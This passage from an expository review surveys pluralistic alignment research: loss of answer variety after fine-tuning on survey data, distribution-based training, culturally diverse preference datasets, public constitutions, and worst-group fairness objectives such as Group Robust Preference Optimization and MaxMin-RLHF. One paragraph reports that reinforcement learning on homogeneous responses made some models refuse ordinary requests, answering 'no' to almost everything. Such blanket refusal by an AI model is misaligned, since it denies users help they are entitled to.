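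Copying the majority explains only part of the result, because the fine-tuned models chose the most common answer just 46% to 58% of the time. On one question, 53.8% of people said they trusted people of another nationality somewhat, but nearly all the fine-tuned models answered "do not trust very much" every time. Zhang and colleagues suggest that this cautious answer gets partial credit from both more trusting and less trusting people. But an option chosen by more than half of people always gets the most credit on average, so the models had settled on an answer that did not maximize their score.

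The researchers always took the model's most likely answer, which also exaggerates the loss of variety. A model that had learned the 50–30–20 split exactly would still answer A every time, although it would give all three answers in ordinary use. The human figure of 37.9 is also too high a target, because people with the same country, age and education still disagree for reasons that the prompt leaves out. The comparison with the same models before fine-tuning is fairer, since the researchers tested them in the same way, and it shows that the description of the person had much less effect on the answers after fine-tuning.

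The damage was uneven. For the Nigerian group that the models matched worst, Qwen2.5's alignment fell from 51.5 to 37.6 after training on all 14 countries, although three of the six models improved. When the training data excluded the United States and Australia, all six models aligned less well with this group.

Ziaei (2026), in *The Limits of Simulated Societies*, also found a loss of variety, measured directly by dividing the standard deviation of a model's answers by that of people's answers. A score of 1 means the two spreads are equal. On World Values Survey answers from twelve countries, Llama 3.1 70B scored 1.22 before instruction tuning and 0.59 afterwards, while accuracy improved by only 0.9 percentage points. Further fine-tuning on the survey produced the most accurate model, but its answers had only about half the human spread. This fine-tuning also widened a gap between Western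 and non-Western countries that had appeared during instruction tuning.

### Training on the whole distribution

A natural response to flattening is to train on the share of people who chose each option instead of on a single answer. If 70% of a group choose A and 30% choose B, a training set containing only the most common answer pushes the probability of A towards 100%. Training on the distribution instead minimises the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

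KL(P‖Q) = Σ p_i ln(p_i / q_i),

where p_i is the share of people choosing option *i* and q_i is the model's probability for it. In this example, a model that gives A 99% has a divergence of 0.78. The divergence reaches zero only when the model gives A exactly 70%.

Training on the most common answer can also exaggerate differences between groups. *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* (2026) examined 100 questions on which the most common Democratic and Republican answers were on opposite sides of the scale, but on many of them the two parties' full distributions of answers were similar. A model that learned only the most common answers would treat the parties as completely disagreeing on these questions.

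Suh, Jahanparast and colleagues (2025), in *Language Model Fine-Tuning on Scaled Survey Data*, tested distribution training with SubPOP, a dataset of 3,362 questions and about 70,000 answer distributions from groups within the United States. They trained LoRA adapters on Pew questions and tested them on OpinionQA questions that were not in the training data.

On OpinionQA, fine-tuning reduced Llama 3 70B's average normalised Wasserstein distance from 0.138 with the best prompt to 0.094, a fall of 32%. Llama 2 7B's distance fell from 0.173 to 0.106. Before fine-tuning, the smaller model was barely better than giving every option equal probability, which would have scored 0.178. The improvement carried over to the General Social Survey, run by a different organisation, where Llama 3 70B's distance fell from 0.160 to 0.096. Even the best OpinionQA result was about three times the distance of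 0.031 between repeated samples of real respondents.

These results concern Americans, and opinion may be harder to predict across countries. *Demographic Pluralism* (2026) describes a similar method by Cao and colleagues that trains LoRA adapters on each country's distribution of answers in GlobalOpinionQA.

Training on individual answers can also work if there are enough of them. If 70 people in the training set chose A and 30 chose B, the model's average error is lowest when it predicts 70% for A and 30% for B. Skobelev, Fithian and Han (2026) tested this in *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs*, using LoRA on four small Gemma and Qwen models and three surveys, including the World Values Survey.

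They measured variety by the probability that two independent answers to the same prompt are identical:

C(P) = Σ p_i².

For a 70–30 split, the sum of the squared shares is 0.49 + 0.09, or 0.58. A model that always gives the same answer has a value of 1, for a ratio of 1.72. Before fine-tuning, three of the four models had typical ratios between 1.6 and 2.9. After fine-tuning on enough survey data, all four models had ratios close to 1 on all three surveys.

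Skobelev and colleagues also proved that the difference between a model's C and people's C is at most √KL(P‖Q). Therefore, as training brings the model's distribution closer to the human one, its variety must approach the human level. With too little data, fine-tuning can leave a model either too uniform or too varied. This may be why 20 people per country were not enough in *Aligned but Flattened*, although the two studies also measured variety differently.

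A model's answers can vary by the right amount without reflecting the right opinions. A model that chooses A 30% of the time and B 70% of the time has the same C as the people in the example.

Distribution training also leaves open what a model should answer by default, when the prompt names no group. Suh and colleagues named a group in every prompt, so their training improved answers steered towards a named group. In *What Is Lost in Post-Training?* (2026), models trained on only one political group's majority positions became worse at answering for different groups, and their default answers collapsed towards the trained side. After further training on recognising the groups' positions, steering success recovered to 66% on political questions, but default answers stayed on the trained side 90% of the time. Correcting them would require training examples that name no group, and a decision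 about whose distribution those examples should follow.

The order of training also matters. Skobelev and colleagues note that preference tuning can narrow a model's answers however much preference data is used. A developer who fine-tunes on survey distributions and then runs ordinary preference tuning could lose much of the variety that the first step added.

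## Collecting preferences from a wider range of people

Preference tuning trains a model to favor the kinds of response that raters choose, so it passes on their tastes to the model. Developers decide who the raters are and which responses they see. Most attempts to broaden preference data have focused on who the raters are. But raters can only choose from the responses they are shown, so even a diverse group cannot teach a model an answer that none of those responses contains.

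### Raters from many countries

For *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (2024), Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues recruited 1,500 people born in 75 countries, who held 8,011 conversations with 21 language models in late 2023. Participants chose their own topics, but the researchers asked them to devote two-thirds of their conversations to topics that reflected their values or that people around them would disagree about. Up to four models answered each opening message, and the participant rated every response from "terrible" to "perfect". Each rating is linked to a profile of the participant, so researchers can compare groups.

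Participants largely agreed that responses should be factual, fluent and helpful, giving these qualities average importance scores of 86 to 89 out of 100. They disagreed about whether alignment with values was important, giving it scores that varied widely and averaged 54. People who asked almost the same question, such as whether God exists, preferred different responses.

The rankings also depended on who rated the models. Mistral 7B ranked seven places higher among participants in Africa than it did overall, while Llama 7B ranked seven places lower in Asia. Some of these differences may be due to chance. Kirk and colleagues found that random samples of 100 people often disagreed about which of the top ten models was best.

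To see how the choice of raters affects everyone else, researchers simulated letting a small group pick one model for a whole population. Models picked by 100 American men tended to suit Americans as a whole less well than models picked by a representative sample. Groups of 100 white Americans did better on average satisfaction, but that average hid the fact that their choices suited non-white participants less well.

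Even the most popular model had only a 45% chance of being an American participant's first choice when shown with three others. A single set of default answers will therefore disappoint many users, no matter who rates the responses.

PRISM's participants are still far from representative of the world's population. All of them spoke English and were recruited through an online platform. The researchers deliberately included large British and American samples, and participants overall were disproportionately white, Western and educated.

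### Why similar responses hide disagreement

In *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2026) examined the responses that raters see. They first compared what people want from a chatbot with what chatbots produce. The polling company YouGov recruited a nationally representative sample of 3,000 people in each of five countries: the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Each person saw 20 of 60 everyday requests, such as one for productivity tips, and chose among four responses to each.

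For 70% of the requests, three of the four responses varied along one of the two axes of the cultural map. For example, one leaned towards traditional values, one leaned towards secular-rational values, and one was balanced. The fourth was the default response of Llama 3.3 70B, a model from Meta, where most of the researchers worked. The researchers scored each choice as 0, 0.5 or 1 along the axis and averaged each person's scores. In every country, the averages clustered around the middle, but many people fell clearly into each quarter of the map.

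The researchers then had 21 models answer the same requests freely, 20 times each, and used GPT-4o to judge which values the responses expressed. In English, nearly all the models' scores fell in the secular-rational and self-expression quarter. Only 41% of people's scores fell within the range the models covered. This tendency towards secular-rational and self-expression values was weaker in French, Italian and Portuguese, and in Hindi some models moved towards traditional and survival values.

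On these requests, the models overrepresented one kind of person within each country. This is not straightforward evidence of Western bias, because people's scores were distributed similarly in all five countries. Zhang and colleagues suggest that people in different countries differ less on everyday requests than on survey questions about God or abortion. Recruiting raters in more countries may therefore not add much variety on such requests, although recruiting different kinds of people within a country might.

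The 41% also leaves out cases where someone chose the default Llama response. Americans chose it 61% of the time, Italians 53%, the French 51%, Brazilians 45% and Indians 35%. Random choice among four options would give 25%, so the default was popular in every country. Style may partly explain this, since the default was the only response written without an instruction about values. Including these choices moved people's scores towards self-expression, but a substantial minority in each country still preferred survival values.

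Developers usually produce the responses for a comparison by sampling from a model several times, independently. When the researchers drew four responses this way, at least one expressed traditional values in only 15% of cases, and at least one expressed survival values in 30%, on average across the models. If every response has the same chance *p* of being traditional, then

1 − (1 − p)⁴ = 0.15,

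which gives a *p* of about 4%. Raising the 15% to 60% would take about 23 responses per prompt, and more if some prompts hardly ever produce a traditional response. Few raters would read that many.

Making the model's choice of words more random did not reliably help either. GPT-4o's four responses to "I'm procrastinating, can we chat?" varied in wording but hardly in their attitude to procrastination. All four began with "Of course!" and asked what was on the user's mind.

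Suppose Amina and Ben are rating replies to someone who is grieving. Amina wants religious comfort and Ben dislikes it. Let *t* be the amount of religious comfort in a reply, from 0 to 1. Amina scores each reply at 4*t* and Ben scores it at −4*t*. The formula given earlier converts the difference between a rater's scores for two replies into the probability that the rater prefers one to the other.

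| Replies shown | Amina picks the more religious reply | Ben picks the more religious reply |
|---|---|---|
| Nearly identical (*t* = 0 and 0.05) | 55% | 45% |
| Clearly different (*t* = 0 and 1) | 98% | 2% |

When the replies being compared are nearly identical, two people with opposite tastes both seem to choose at random. Each would have to make about 200 comparisons before the difference between their choices reached two standard errors, the usual threshold for ruling out chance. A few comparisons are enough when the replies are clearly different.

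Hiring a thousand more people like Amina would show that they slightly prefer one of two secular replies. The model would still learn almost nothing about how to write the religious reply they want, because it would have no example of one.

Different replies are not enough either. If the developer pools Amina's and Ben's choices, the religious reply wins half the time. The fitted gap between the two scores is then ln(0.5/0.5), or zero, so the scores don't reflect the disagreement. The data must record who made each choice, and the training objective must use that information through fairness constraints.

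### Producing responses that differ

As a remedy, Zhang and colleagues propose negatively correlated sampling, in which including one kind of response makes another of the same kind less likely. Their version needs only a prompt. Instead of sampling a model four times, they ask it once to "generate four responses that represent diverse values". The model writes the responses one after another, so each can differ from those before it.

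In the procrastination example, one of GPT-4o's responses now included an offer to talk through the task the user was avoiding, and another included a remark that life isn't all about productivity. Across the models, the share of sets with at least one traditional response rose from 15% to 60%, and the share with a survival response rose from 30% to 53%. The prompt mentioned neither kind of value, so the models could already express both but rarely did so by default.

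The researchers next tested whether models learn more from such responses. They built three datasets from PRISM's opening messages, using 5,463 for training and 608 for testing. The first contained responses that Llama 3.3 70B generated independently, the second contained the original PRISM responses from 21 models, and the third contained negatively correlated responses from Llama alone. They used GPT-4o to simulate a rater who always prefers one kind of value, such as traditional values.

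The table shows results for Llama 3.3 70B, fine-tuned on the chosen responses and then trained with direct preference optimisation, which uses pairs of chosen and rejected responses without a separate reward model. Each figure is the percentage of comparisons in which GPT-4o judged that the tuned model expressed the desired value more than the original did, so 50% means no change.

| Value the rater prefers | Independent responses, one model | Independent responses, 21 models | Negatively correlated responses, one model |
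|---|---|---|---|
| Traditional | 49.8 | 52.9 | 81.6 |
| Secular-rational | 51.0 | 51.9 | 64.0 |
| Survival | 58.1 | 60.0 | 85.2 |
| Self-expression | 59.0 | 61.5 | 87.1 |

Combining responses from 21 models barely helped, because the models were so alike. Changing how a single model produced its responses helped much more. The pattern held for another size of Llama and for three other methods of learning from the choices. Negatively correlated responses gave the best result in 31 of the 32 combinations of value, method and model. The exception was the smaller Llama when it received examples of survival-oriented choices in its prompt, without any training.

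The comparison is less fair for one method, a form of reinforcement learning. When the responses were alike and the rater preferred traditional or survival values, this training tended to make models refuse requests, and some answered "no" to almost everything. To prevent this, the researchers often used a stronger penalty to keep those models close to their starting point, which also limited how much they could learn. The results in the table do not have this problem, because the penalty was the same for all three datasets.

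GPT-4o both chose the preferred responses and judged the results. It agreed with the researchers' own labels about 86% of the time on the traditional axis and 78% on the survival axis. Although GPT-4o is an imperfect judge, its ratings can still show that a model learned GPT-4o's preferences, which was the purpose of the test. But the experiment steered models towards one value at a time, so it does not show that the resulting default answers would be balanced.

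### The Community Alignment dataset

Zhang and colleagues then used the method to build Community Alignment, a dataset of 233,319 comparisons made by 3,603 people in the same five countries, in two rounds during 2025. In the first turn of each conversation, raters saw three negatively correlated responses and one default response. In later turns, all four were negatively correlated. The researchers told raters to follow their own opinions and ignore what the company might want.

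| | Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data | PRISM | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparisons | 169,352 | 27,172 | 233,319 |
| Raters | 115 | 1,500 | 3,603 |
| Comparisons not in English | 0% | 1% | 66% |
| Typical number of conversations per rater | Unknown | 6 | 26 |

The languages other than English are French, Italian, Portuguese and Hindi. India supplied 1,192 raters and Brazil 703, together just over half the total. At least ten people rated the responses to each of 2,582 prompts, so a developer can see how their opinions differ. Raters also explained their choice in 44% of comparisons.

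The sample is less representative than it looks from these numbers. Instructions and written explanations were in English, so every rater needed some English. About 82% of the Indian raters had completed at least post-secondary education, and 69% were men. People over 55 often needed help by video call to use the software. In Italy, 27% of raters described themselves as left-leaning and 9% as right-leaning. The researchers provide a subset of 2,215 people balanced by age, gender and ethnicity, but not by education or politics.

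Zhang and colleagues leave training models on the finished dataset to others. A convincing test would be to tune two copies of the same model, one on Community Alignment and the other on an equally large set of independently sampled responses, and compare both with national surveys. The dataset has no raters from Africa, the Middle East or East Asia, so it may do little to help models represent views specific to those regions.

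### Asking the public to write the rules

People can also influence a model by proposing rules for it. In Anthropic's Constitutional AI method, a model compares responses using a written list of principles, called a constitution, and the model's judgements replace some of the raters' choices. Whoever writes the principles then has much of the influence that raters would have had.

Anthropic and the non-profit Collective Intelligence Project tested a constitution written by the public. In *Collective Constitutional AI*, Huang, Liao and colleagues (2024) recruited 1,002 American adults who resembled the national population in age, gender, income and geography and had some familiarity with generative AI. Participants proposed rules and voted on one another's proposals, casting 38,252 votes. After the researchers removed duplicates, nonsense and irrelevant suggestions, 275 statements remained.

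A simple majority vote would have let the largest group decide. The researchers instead sorted participants into two opinion groups by their voting patterns and scored each statement *s* by multiplying the groups' levels of agreement:

consensus(s) = P(agree in group A) × P(agree in group B).

Suppose group A has 750 members and group B has 250. If 98% of A and 65% of B support a rule, about 90% of all participants support it, but its score is 0.98 × 0.65, or 0.64. A rule with 86% support in both groups scores 0.74. The effective threshold for inclusion was 0.723, so only the second rule would pass, although fewer people support it.

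*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) criticizes the process as a kind of majority rule. The scoring partly addresses this criticism, because a large group cannot impose a rule that a smaller one rejects. But it protects only the groups that the sorting method identifies, so a minority scattered across both groups could still lose every vote. The scoring also favors rules that hardly anyone opposes, so it offers little guidance on the contested questions where the overrepresentation of some viewpoints matters most.

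About half of the ideas in the public constitution also appeared in Anthropic's own. The public version emphasized objectivity, impartiality and accessibility for people with disabilities more. Huang and colleagues trained one model on each constitution and kept everything else the same. The two models performed almost equally well in tests of knowledge and mathematics. The public model relied less on stereotypes in all nine categories of a standard bias test. The improvement was comparatively large for disability, which fits the public constitution's greater emphasis on accessibility.

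The public model matched American political opinion less closely than the other model, scoring 2 to 3 percentage points lower on OpinionQA for every group from very liberal to very conservative. The researchers attribute this to the public model refusing more often to give an opinion, probably because the public's rules called for impartiality. A model that follows the public's rules may therefore score worse on an opinion survey, because what people want a chatbot to say can differ from what they think themselves. The experiment also could not reduce American influence relative to other countries, since every participant lived in the United States.

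### OpenAI's international consultation

OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) consulted about 1,000 people in 19 countries, including Mexico, South Africa, India, Kenya and Japan. About a third lived in the United States. Participants had to read English but could explain their choices in their own language. They ranked four responses to each of 5 to 20 prompts on sensitive subjects. As in Community Alignment, the responses differed by design. Three represented different opinions about the best answer, and GPT-4o wrote the fourth.

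OpenAI compared these rankings with its Model Spec, the document that describes how its models should behave. GPT-5 Thinking ranked the same responses according to the Spec and agreed with participants about 80% of the time. Disagreements were concentrated in political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories. The 80% figure is hard to interpret because GPT-5 had already learned from human preferences and may have agreed with people for reasons unrelated to the Spec. It is also an average over a group in which Americans had the most weight, so agreement could be much lower elsewhere.

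OpenAI turned the disagreements into proposed changes, adopted some and deferred or rejected others. LLMBase's *OpenAI Collective Alignment Model Spec Update* (2025) reports that the updates concerned guidelines for political content. OpenAI's internal reviewers also considered risks that individual rankings could not capture, such as large-scale political manipulation. The company focused on preferences that participants shared and did not ask them whether the final proposals matched what they had meant.

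In *CoVal* (2026), a later release, Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues at OpenAI published about 15,000 criteria that the same participants had rated or written for judging responses. The full version includes conflicting criteria, while the core version keeps at most four per prompt, chosen for high ratings and compatibility with one another. The core version can therefore leave out preferences that participants did not share.

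One prompt was about the economic advantages of polygyny in rural Senegal. In the full version, one criterion required relevant Islamic context, while another barred religious commentary unless the user requested it. The core version included neither criterion. It required a neutral tone, cited evidence, a mention of gender equality and simple analogies, but did not reflect the view that the practice makes no sense without its religious background.

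Another prompt came from a parent who wanted help talking to a child about "our beliefs on being gay". One core criterion was that the response should affirm that same-sex relationships are as morally legitimate as heterosexual ones. A group drawn mainly from Nigeria, where disapproval of homosexuality is nearly universal, would probably not have produced this criterion. Hitzig and colleagues acknowledge that the core version often reflects the dominant views among participants.

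They also tested the criteria on 297 new people from 31 countries. When two responses scored differently, these people preferred the higher-scoring one a little over 60% of the time, about as often as the original participants did. The criteria applied to new people to some extent, but still did not predict many individual choices.

Public consultation remains advisory at OpenAI. According to OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), any employee can propose a change, and staff from across the company approve the final text. Changes can come from public feedback, as well as from problems found in testing, new safety policies and new products. Participants from Kenya or India can therefore raise disagreements with the company, but its staff decide whether the default answers change.

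## Putting fairness constraints into the training objective

Neither recording who made each choice, as Community Alignment does, nor collecting the same amount of data from every group is enough by itself to make a model serve everyone equally well. In *Group Alignment-Induced Sycophancy*, Zhao, Xiao and colleagues (2026) used preference tuning to adapt four models with 3 to 8 billion parameters to each of 13 groups of Americans. They compared groups such as Democrats and Republicans, using the same number of training pairs on the same questions for each group in a comparison. Averaged across the models, the match with every group's most common answers improved, but the gap between the best- and worst-matched groups grew in every comparison. Democrats started ahead of Republicans and gained more, which roughly doubled the gap. The growth was statistically clear for politics, gender and marital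 status, but not for education or income. The gaps grew even though each group had its own adapter and so did not compete with the others for influence over one model.

A fairness constraint makes such gaps part of what training minimises.

### From error rates to open-ended answers

Suppose a company wants a classifier, a model that sorts inputs into fixed categories, to detect hate speech in posts, 90% of which are in English and 10% in Arabic. One version gets 5% of English posts and 15% of Arabic posts wrong. Another gets 8% and 9% wrong. The average error is 6.0% for the first and 8.1% for the second, so training that minimises the average selects the first version, even though it is much worse in Arabic.

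The company could require the two error rates to differ by at most 2 percentage points. To build this constraint into training, it adds a penalty with a multiplier, λ, and minimises

average error + λ × (gap between the groups − 2).

The totals are now 6.0 + 8λ and 8.1 − λ, so the more even version has the lower total once λ is above about 0.23. The company doesn't have to guess λ, because the training program can raise it while the gap is over the limit and lower it, though never below zero, while the gap is under the limit.

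A classifier with 15% errors in both languages would satisfy a limit on the gap, even though Arabic speakers would gain nothing and English speakers would lose a lot. Minimising the worst-group loss, the error of whichever group the model serves worst, does not reward making the other group worse off. By that measure, the 8–9% version scores 9% and the other two score 15%.

An open-ended answer has no error rate to put into either formula. If a user asks what to do about parents who oppose a marriage, no category is correct. A developer first has to choose the groups, which might be countries, religions or generations, and then a loss. The loss could measure the distance between the model's answers and survey responses, or how poorly the model predicts which of two responses the group's members prefer. These choices can change who counts as worst served.

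### The preference loss

Direct preference optimisation supplies a loss of the second kind. It inverts the earlier formula for preference tuning, in which the gap between two responses' scores determines how much training changes the odds of producing one rather than the other. At the optimum, the gap equals β times the logarithm of the factor by which those odds have changed, so a developer can calculate the gap from the model itself.

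For a prompt *x*, let y_w be the response a rater chose and y_l the one they rejected. Let π be the model in training and π_ref the copy saved before preference tuning began. Then

h = ln[π(y_w | x) / π_ref(y_w | x)] − ln[π(y_l | x) / π_ref(y_l | x)],

loss = −ln[1 / (1 + e^(−βh))].

The quantity *h* measures how much training has raised the chosen response's probability relative to the rejected one's, and the loss falls as *h* rises. With β = 1, for example, the loss is 0.69 before training. It falls to 0.29 if training triples the odds of the chosen response over the rejected one, and rises to 1.39 if training cuts those odds to a third of their starting value.

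Training normally minimises the average of this loss over all comparisons. Suppose 80% of the comparisons on a prompt come from people who prefer A and 20% from people who prefer B. The average loss is lowest when the odds of A quadruple, which leaves a loss of 0.22 for the majority and 1.61 for the minority. *Procedural Fairness Failures in RLHF from Preference Averaging* (2026) attributes the poor service that minority groups receive to this averaging, based on experiments with controlled preference data.

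### Training for the worst-served group

Ramesh, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF*, replaced the average with the highest group loss. If L_g(π) is the average preference loss on the comparisons from group *g*, Group Robust Preference Optimization looks for the model that minimises

max_g L_g(π).

The worst-served group can change from one moment to the next, so the algorithm shifts its attention gradually. It gives each group a weight α_g, with all the weights adding up to 1, and trains the model on the weighted total of the group losses. The total is largest when all the weight is on the worst group, so minimising the largest possible total is the same problem as minimising the worst-group loss. Each training step has four parts:

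1. Pick a group at random, in proportion to its share of the data, and one comparison from that group.
2. Multiply the group's weight by e^(η × loss), where η is a step size.
3. Rescale all the weights so that they add up to 1 again.
4. Adjust the model to reduce the loss on that comparison, with a larger adjustment if the group has a larger weight.

The algorithm also divides by the group's share of the data in parts 2 and 4. Without this correction, large groups would gain influence just because the algorithm picks them more often.

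A simplified example ignores group size and updates every group's weight at each step. Two groups start with weights of 0.5 each, their losses are 0.4 and 0.9, and η is 1. The new weights before rescaling are 0.5 × e^0.4 = 0.75 and 0.5 × e^0.9 = 1.23. Dividing by their total gives about 0.38 and 0.62. If the losses stay the same, the next step gives 0.27 and 0.73.

The weights depend on all the losses so far, not only the latest ones. If the two groups' losses become equal after two steps, the weights stay at 0.27 and 0.73. They move back only when the second group's loss falls below the first group's.

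Ramesh and colleagues proved that the worst-group loss of the model averaged over *T* steps approaches the lowest possible value, with an error that shrinks in proportion to 1/√T. The proof requires a convex loss, meaning one in which any local minimum is also the lowest point overall. The loss is convex when a developer trains only a language model's last layer, but the researchers trained all the layers in their language model test.

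### The five-country test

That test used Gemma-2B, a small Google model, and GlobalOpinionQA questions from Nigeria, Egypt, India, China and Japan. For each country and question, Ramesh and colleagues treated the most common answer as the chosen response and a randomly selected alternative as the rejected one. They first fine-tuned the model on the most common answers, then compared ordinary preference tuning with the worst-group version.

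Both versions used a squared loss, (h − 1/(2β))², which is lowest when *h* equals the target, 1/(2β). The logarithmic loss keeps falling as *h* grows, so it can push a model towards near-certainty. With β set to 0.01, the target is 50 and the squared loss starts at 2,500. This is why the researchers needed a step size of 0.0000005, compared with 1 in the example above.

On average over five runs, worst-group training lowered the highest loss among the countries and raised the lowest accuracy. It also narrowed the gap between the best- and worst-served countries. The paper charts these results but does not give the values or an average across countries, so the size of the gain and any drop in overall performance are hard to judge.

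The algorithm raised the weights of the two countries that had the lowest accuracy at the start. These were Egypt and Japan, if the charts number the countries in the order the paper lists them. Japan had the most questions of any country, 712, so a correction based only on the amount of data would have missed its low accuracy. In the same paper's simulations, weighting groups by size worked almost as well as worst-group training when the groups differed only in size, but it fell well behind when their preferences also differed.

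The test does not show that the method reduces Western overrepresentation. Every prompt began with "Opinion of people in" and the country's name, so the test did not measure how the model answers when no country is named. None of the five countries is Western, so the test also cannot show whether the model's match with American opinion changed.

### A reward for each group

In *MaxMin-RLHF*, Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024) trained a single model to serve several groups without naming any of them in the prompt. This setup is closer to the problem of default answers, although the groups were simulated and did not represent countries.

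Their method learns a separate reward model for each group without requiring group labels in advance. It assigns each rater to the reward model that best predicts that rater's choices, retrains each reward model on the choices of its assigned raters, and repeats. It then trains the language model with reinforcement learning, updating it at each step to raise the reward of the group whose average reward is lowest. Group Robust Preference Optimization needs no reward models, but it requires group labels.

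To show why one reward model is not enough, the researchers used GPT-4 to simulate two groups of raters with different preferences and varied the groups' sizes. The table shows how often a single reward model correctly predicted each group's choices.

| Majority to minority raters | Accuracy for the majority | Accuracy for the minority |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 1 | 66.8% | 70.4% |
| 2 to 1 | 72.8% | 48.8% |
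| 6 to 1 | 72.4% | 45.2% |
| 10 to 1 | 71.6% | 42.0% |

When the majority had twice as many raters as the minority, the reward model predicted the minority's choices no better than chance. At a ratio of 10 to 1, it usually favored the response the minority had rejected. Chakraborty and colleagues also proved that a single reward model's error for a group has a lower limit, which rises as the group's preferences become more distinctive and as its share of the raters falls.

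They then trained a 7-billion-parameter version of Tülu 2 and had GPT-4 judge, from each group's point of view, how often its responses beat the original model's. Across three pairs of groups, training on a single reward learned from a dataset with 10 times as much majority as minority data gave the minority groups a win rate of 45% to 46%. The new method raised that to 56% to 60%, and the majority groups also did slightly better than they had with the single reward.

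That comparison overstates the method's advantage, because the method appears to have learned its two rewards from evenly split raters. A single reward trained on evenly split raters is a fairer baseline, and it gave those groups win rates of 52% to 54%. Against that baseline, the advantage shrinks to between 2 and 8 points. With only 50 test prompts, each win rate has a standard error of about 7 points, so the consistent direction across the three pairs is better evidence than the size of any one difference.

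### The cost to everyone else

Concentrating on the worst-served group can make a model worse on average. Ramesh and colleagues saw this in their simulations and proposed a compromise, which minimises

(1 − χ) × average group loss + χ × worst-group loss.

Setting χ to 0 gives ordinary training on equally weighted groups, and setting it to 1 gives pure worst-group training. Raising χ lowered the worst-group loss but increased the average loss. The developer chooses χ, and so has to decide how much accuracy for most people to give up to improve accuracy for the few. *Projection Optimization* (2025) also treats the worst-group objective as one extreme of a wider family of objectives.

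In *APPA*, Srewa, Zhao and Elmalaki (2026) found that the drawback is partly avoidable. They trained three models with 0.6 to 3 billion parameters to state a distribution of answers to each question, and rewarded them for how closely it matched each country's distribution. They compared three ways of combining the countries' rewards: taking the average, taking the lowest, and giving more weight to countries with lower past rewards. In the third method, a country's weight is proportional to e^((1 − *h*)/0.1), where *h* is a running average of its rewards. Two countries with averages of 0.7 and 0.8 would get weights of 73% and 27%, and no country's weight reaches zero.

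On GlobalOpinionQA, the weighted version had the highest average score and the highest worst-country score for all three models. For Gemma 2 2B, these were 0.861 and 0.843 out of 1. Training only on the lowest reward did worse on both measures, including the worst-country score it was meant to improve, probably because it ignores the information in the other countries' rewards at each step. But on OpinionQA, which compares groups of Americans, the lowest-reward rule did better for the smallest model, with an average of 0.823 compared with 0.780 for the weighted version.

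This experiment is more relevant to default answers than the five-country test, because it scored the same stated distribution against every country. But a model can state a distribution without following it in its own answers. Srewa and colleagues also trained and scored the models against another model's predictions of the countries' answers rather than the survey results, because many countries had not answered every question. The results would not show any errors in those predictions.

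### Small groups and noisy losses

A worst-group method has to identify the worst-served group, which is hardest when groups are small. In the five-country test, China had 309 questions, and the researchers held out a tenth of them for testing. With about 31 questions and a true accuracy of 75%, the measured accuracy has a standard error of about 8 points. If five countries each had 31 test questions and that same true accuracy, the lowest measured score would still be around 66% on average. An algorithm that uses these scores may therefore prioritize a country whose low score is due to chance.

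The correction for group size adds to the problem because it multiplies the effect of each Chinese comparison by about 8 and of each Japanese one by less than 4, so an unusual or mistaken Chinese answer does more damage. In one of Ramesh and colleagues' simulations with the squared loss, worst-group training lowered the worst loss on held-out comparisons but led to worse decisions than ordinary training.

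MaxMin-RLHF has a similar weakness, because it learns each group's reward only from that group's raters. Its developers showed that it could satisfy both an 80% majority that liked positive film reviews and a 20% minority that liked short ones. In *SharedRep-RLHF*, Mukherjee, Bullo and Gündüz (2025) repeated the experiment with smaller minorities and got worse results for the minority. MaxMin-RLHF brought the two groups close to parity only when the minority made up about 20% of the raters, a share few countries would have in a global dataset.

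As a remedy, Mukherjee and colleagues model each group's reward as a mixture of the same few traits. Data from all groups help to identify the traits, so a small group's own data are needed only to determine its mixture. In tests on film reviews, mathematics and dialogue, this raised win rates over MaxMin-RLHF by up to 20%. The approach depends on groups having much in common. If a small group wants something no other group wants, the shared traits may not include it.

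*TPO* (2026) trains for the worst weighting of the groups. To address noise, it also trains for the worst plausible errors in raters' choices and the worst plausible changes in the prompts.

### Choosing the groups

A worst-group objective protects only the groups on the developer's list. Suppose those groups are countries, and the model's loss is 0.3 for 90% of one country's people and 1.2 for a religious minority that makes up the other 10%. The country's average loss is 0.39. If another country has a loss of 0.5 throughout, the algorithm will give that country more weight, even though the first country's minority has the highest loss. In the Bielik experiment, country averages hid the redistribution of bias in the same way.

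Finer groups would reveal the minority but leave less data for each group. The Bielik experiment already had 72 possible groups for only three countries. Grouping raters by their choices, as Chakraborty and colleagues do, avoids the need for demographic labels, but the developer must still set the number of groups. They knew the right number in their simulation because they had created two groups, but nobody knows the right number for the world.

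A group can also have a high loss because its members disagree with each other, even if the model fits them as well as possible. If a country splits evenly between two responses, the logarithmic loss cannot average less than 0.69 even for a perfect model. If 95% agree, it can fall to 0.20. The algorithm would keep shifting weight to the divided country even after the model could no longer improve there. One solution is to subtract from each group's loss the lowest loss achievable for that group, which a developer can estimate by training a model on that group alone.

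The five-country test avoided this difficulty by marking the most common answer as the preferred one in every comparison. This treats each country as having a single opinion, so it risks losing minority views, just as fine-tuning on the most common answers does.

*No Preference Left Behind* (2024) proposes Group Distributional Preference Optimization, which trains a model on the spread of beliefs within a group. On one question about the European Union's climate policy, 56% of the group held the majority view. Direct preference optimisation leaned towards that view, while the new method also produced a response expressing a view that only 8% held. For Pythia-2.8B, the Jensen-Shannon divergence between the model's output and the group's opinions was 0.352 with direct preference optimisation and 0.068 with the new method. A developer could combine this method with reweighting by using the distance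 between the model's answers and each country's full answer distribution as the loss, and giving more weight to the countries with the largest distances.

### When groups want opposite answers

No weighting can make one answer satisfy people who want opposite things. In the earlier example, 80% of people prefer response A and 20% prefer B. The worst-group loss is lowest when training leaves the odds unchanged, which gives both groups a loss of 0.69. This is much better for the minority, whose loss is 1.61 under ordinary training. But the model has learned nothing from either group, and the average loss has risen from 0.50 to 0.69.

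The same happens on the survey question about democracy and the economy. The default distribution that minimizes the largest distance from American, Turkish and Russian opinion puts 62% on the economy, 21 points from both the American figure (41%) and the Russian figure (83%). It matches no country's opinion, and Turkish opinion has no effect on it because the midpoint depends only on the two extremes.

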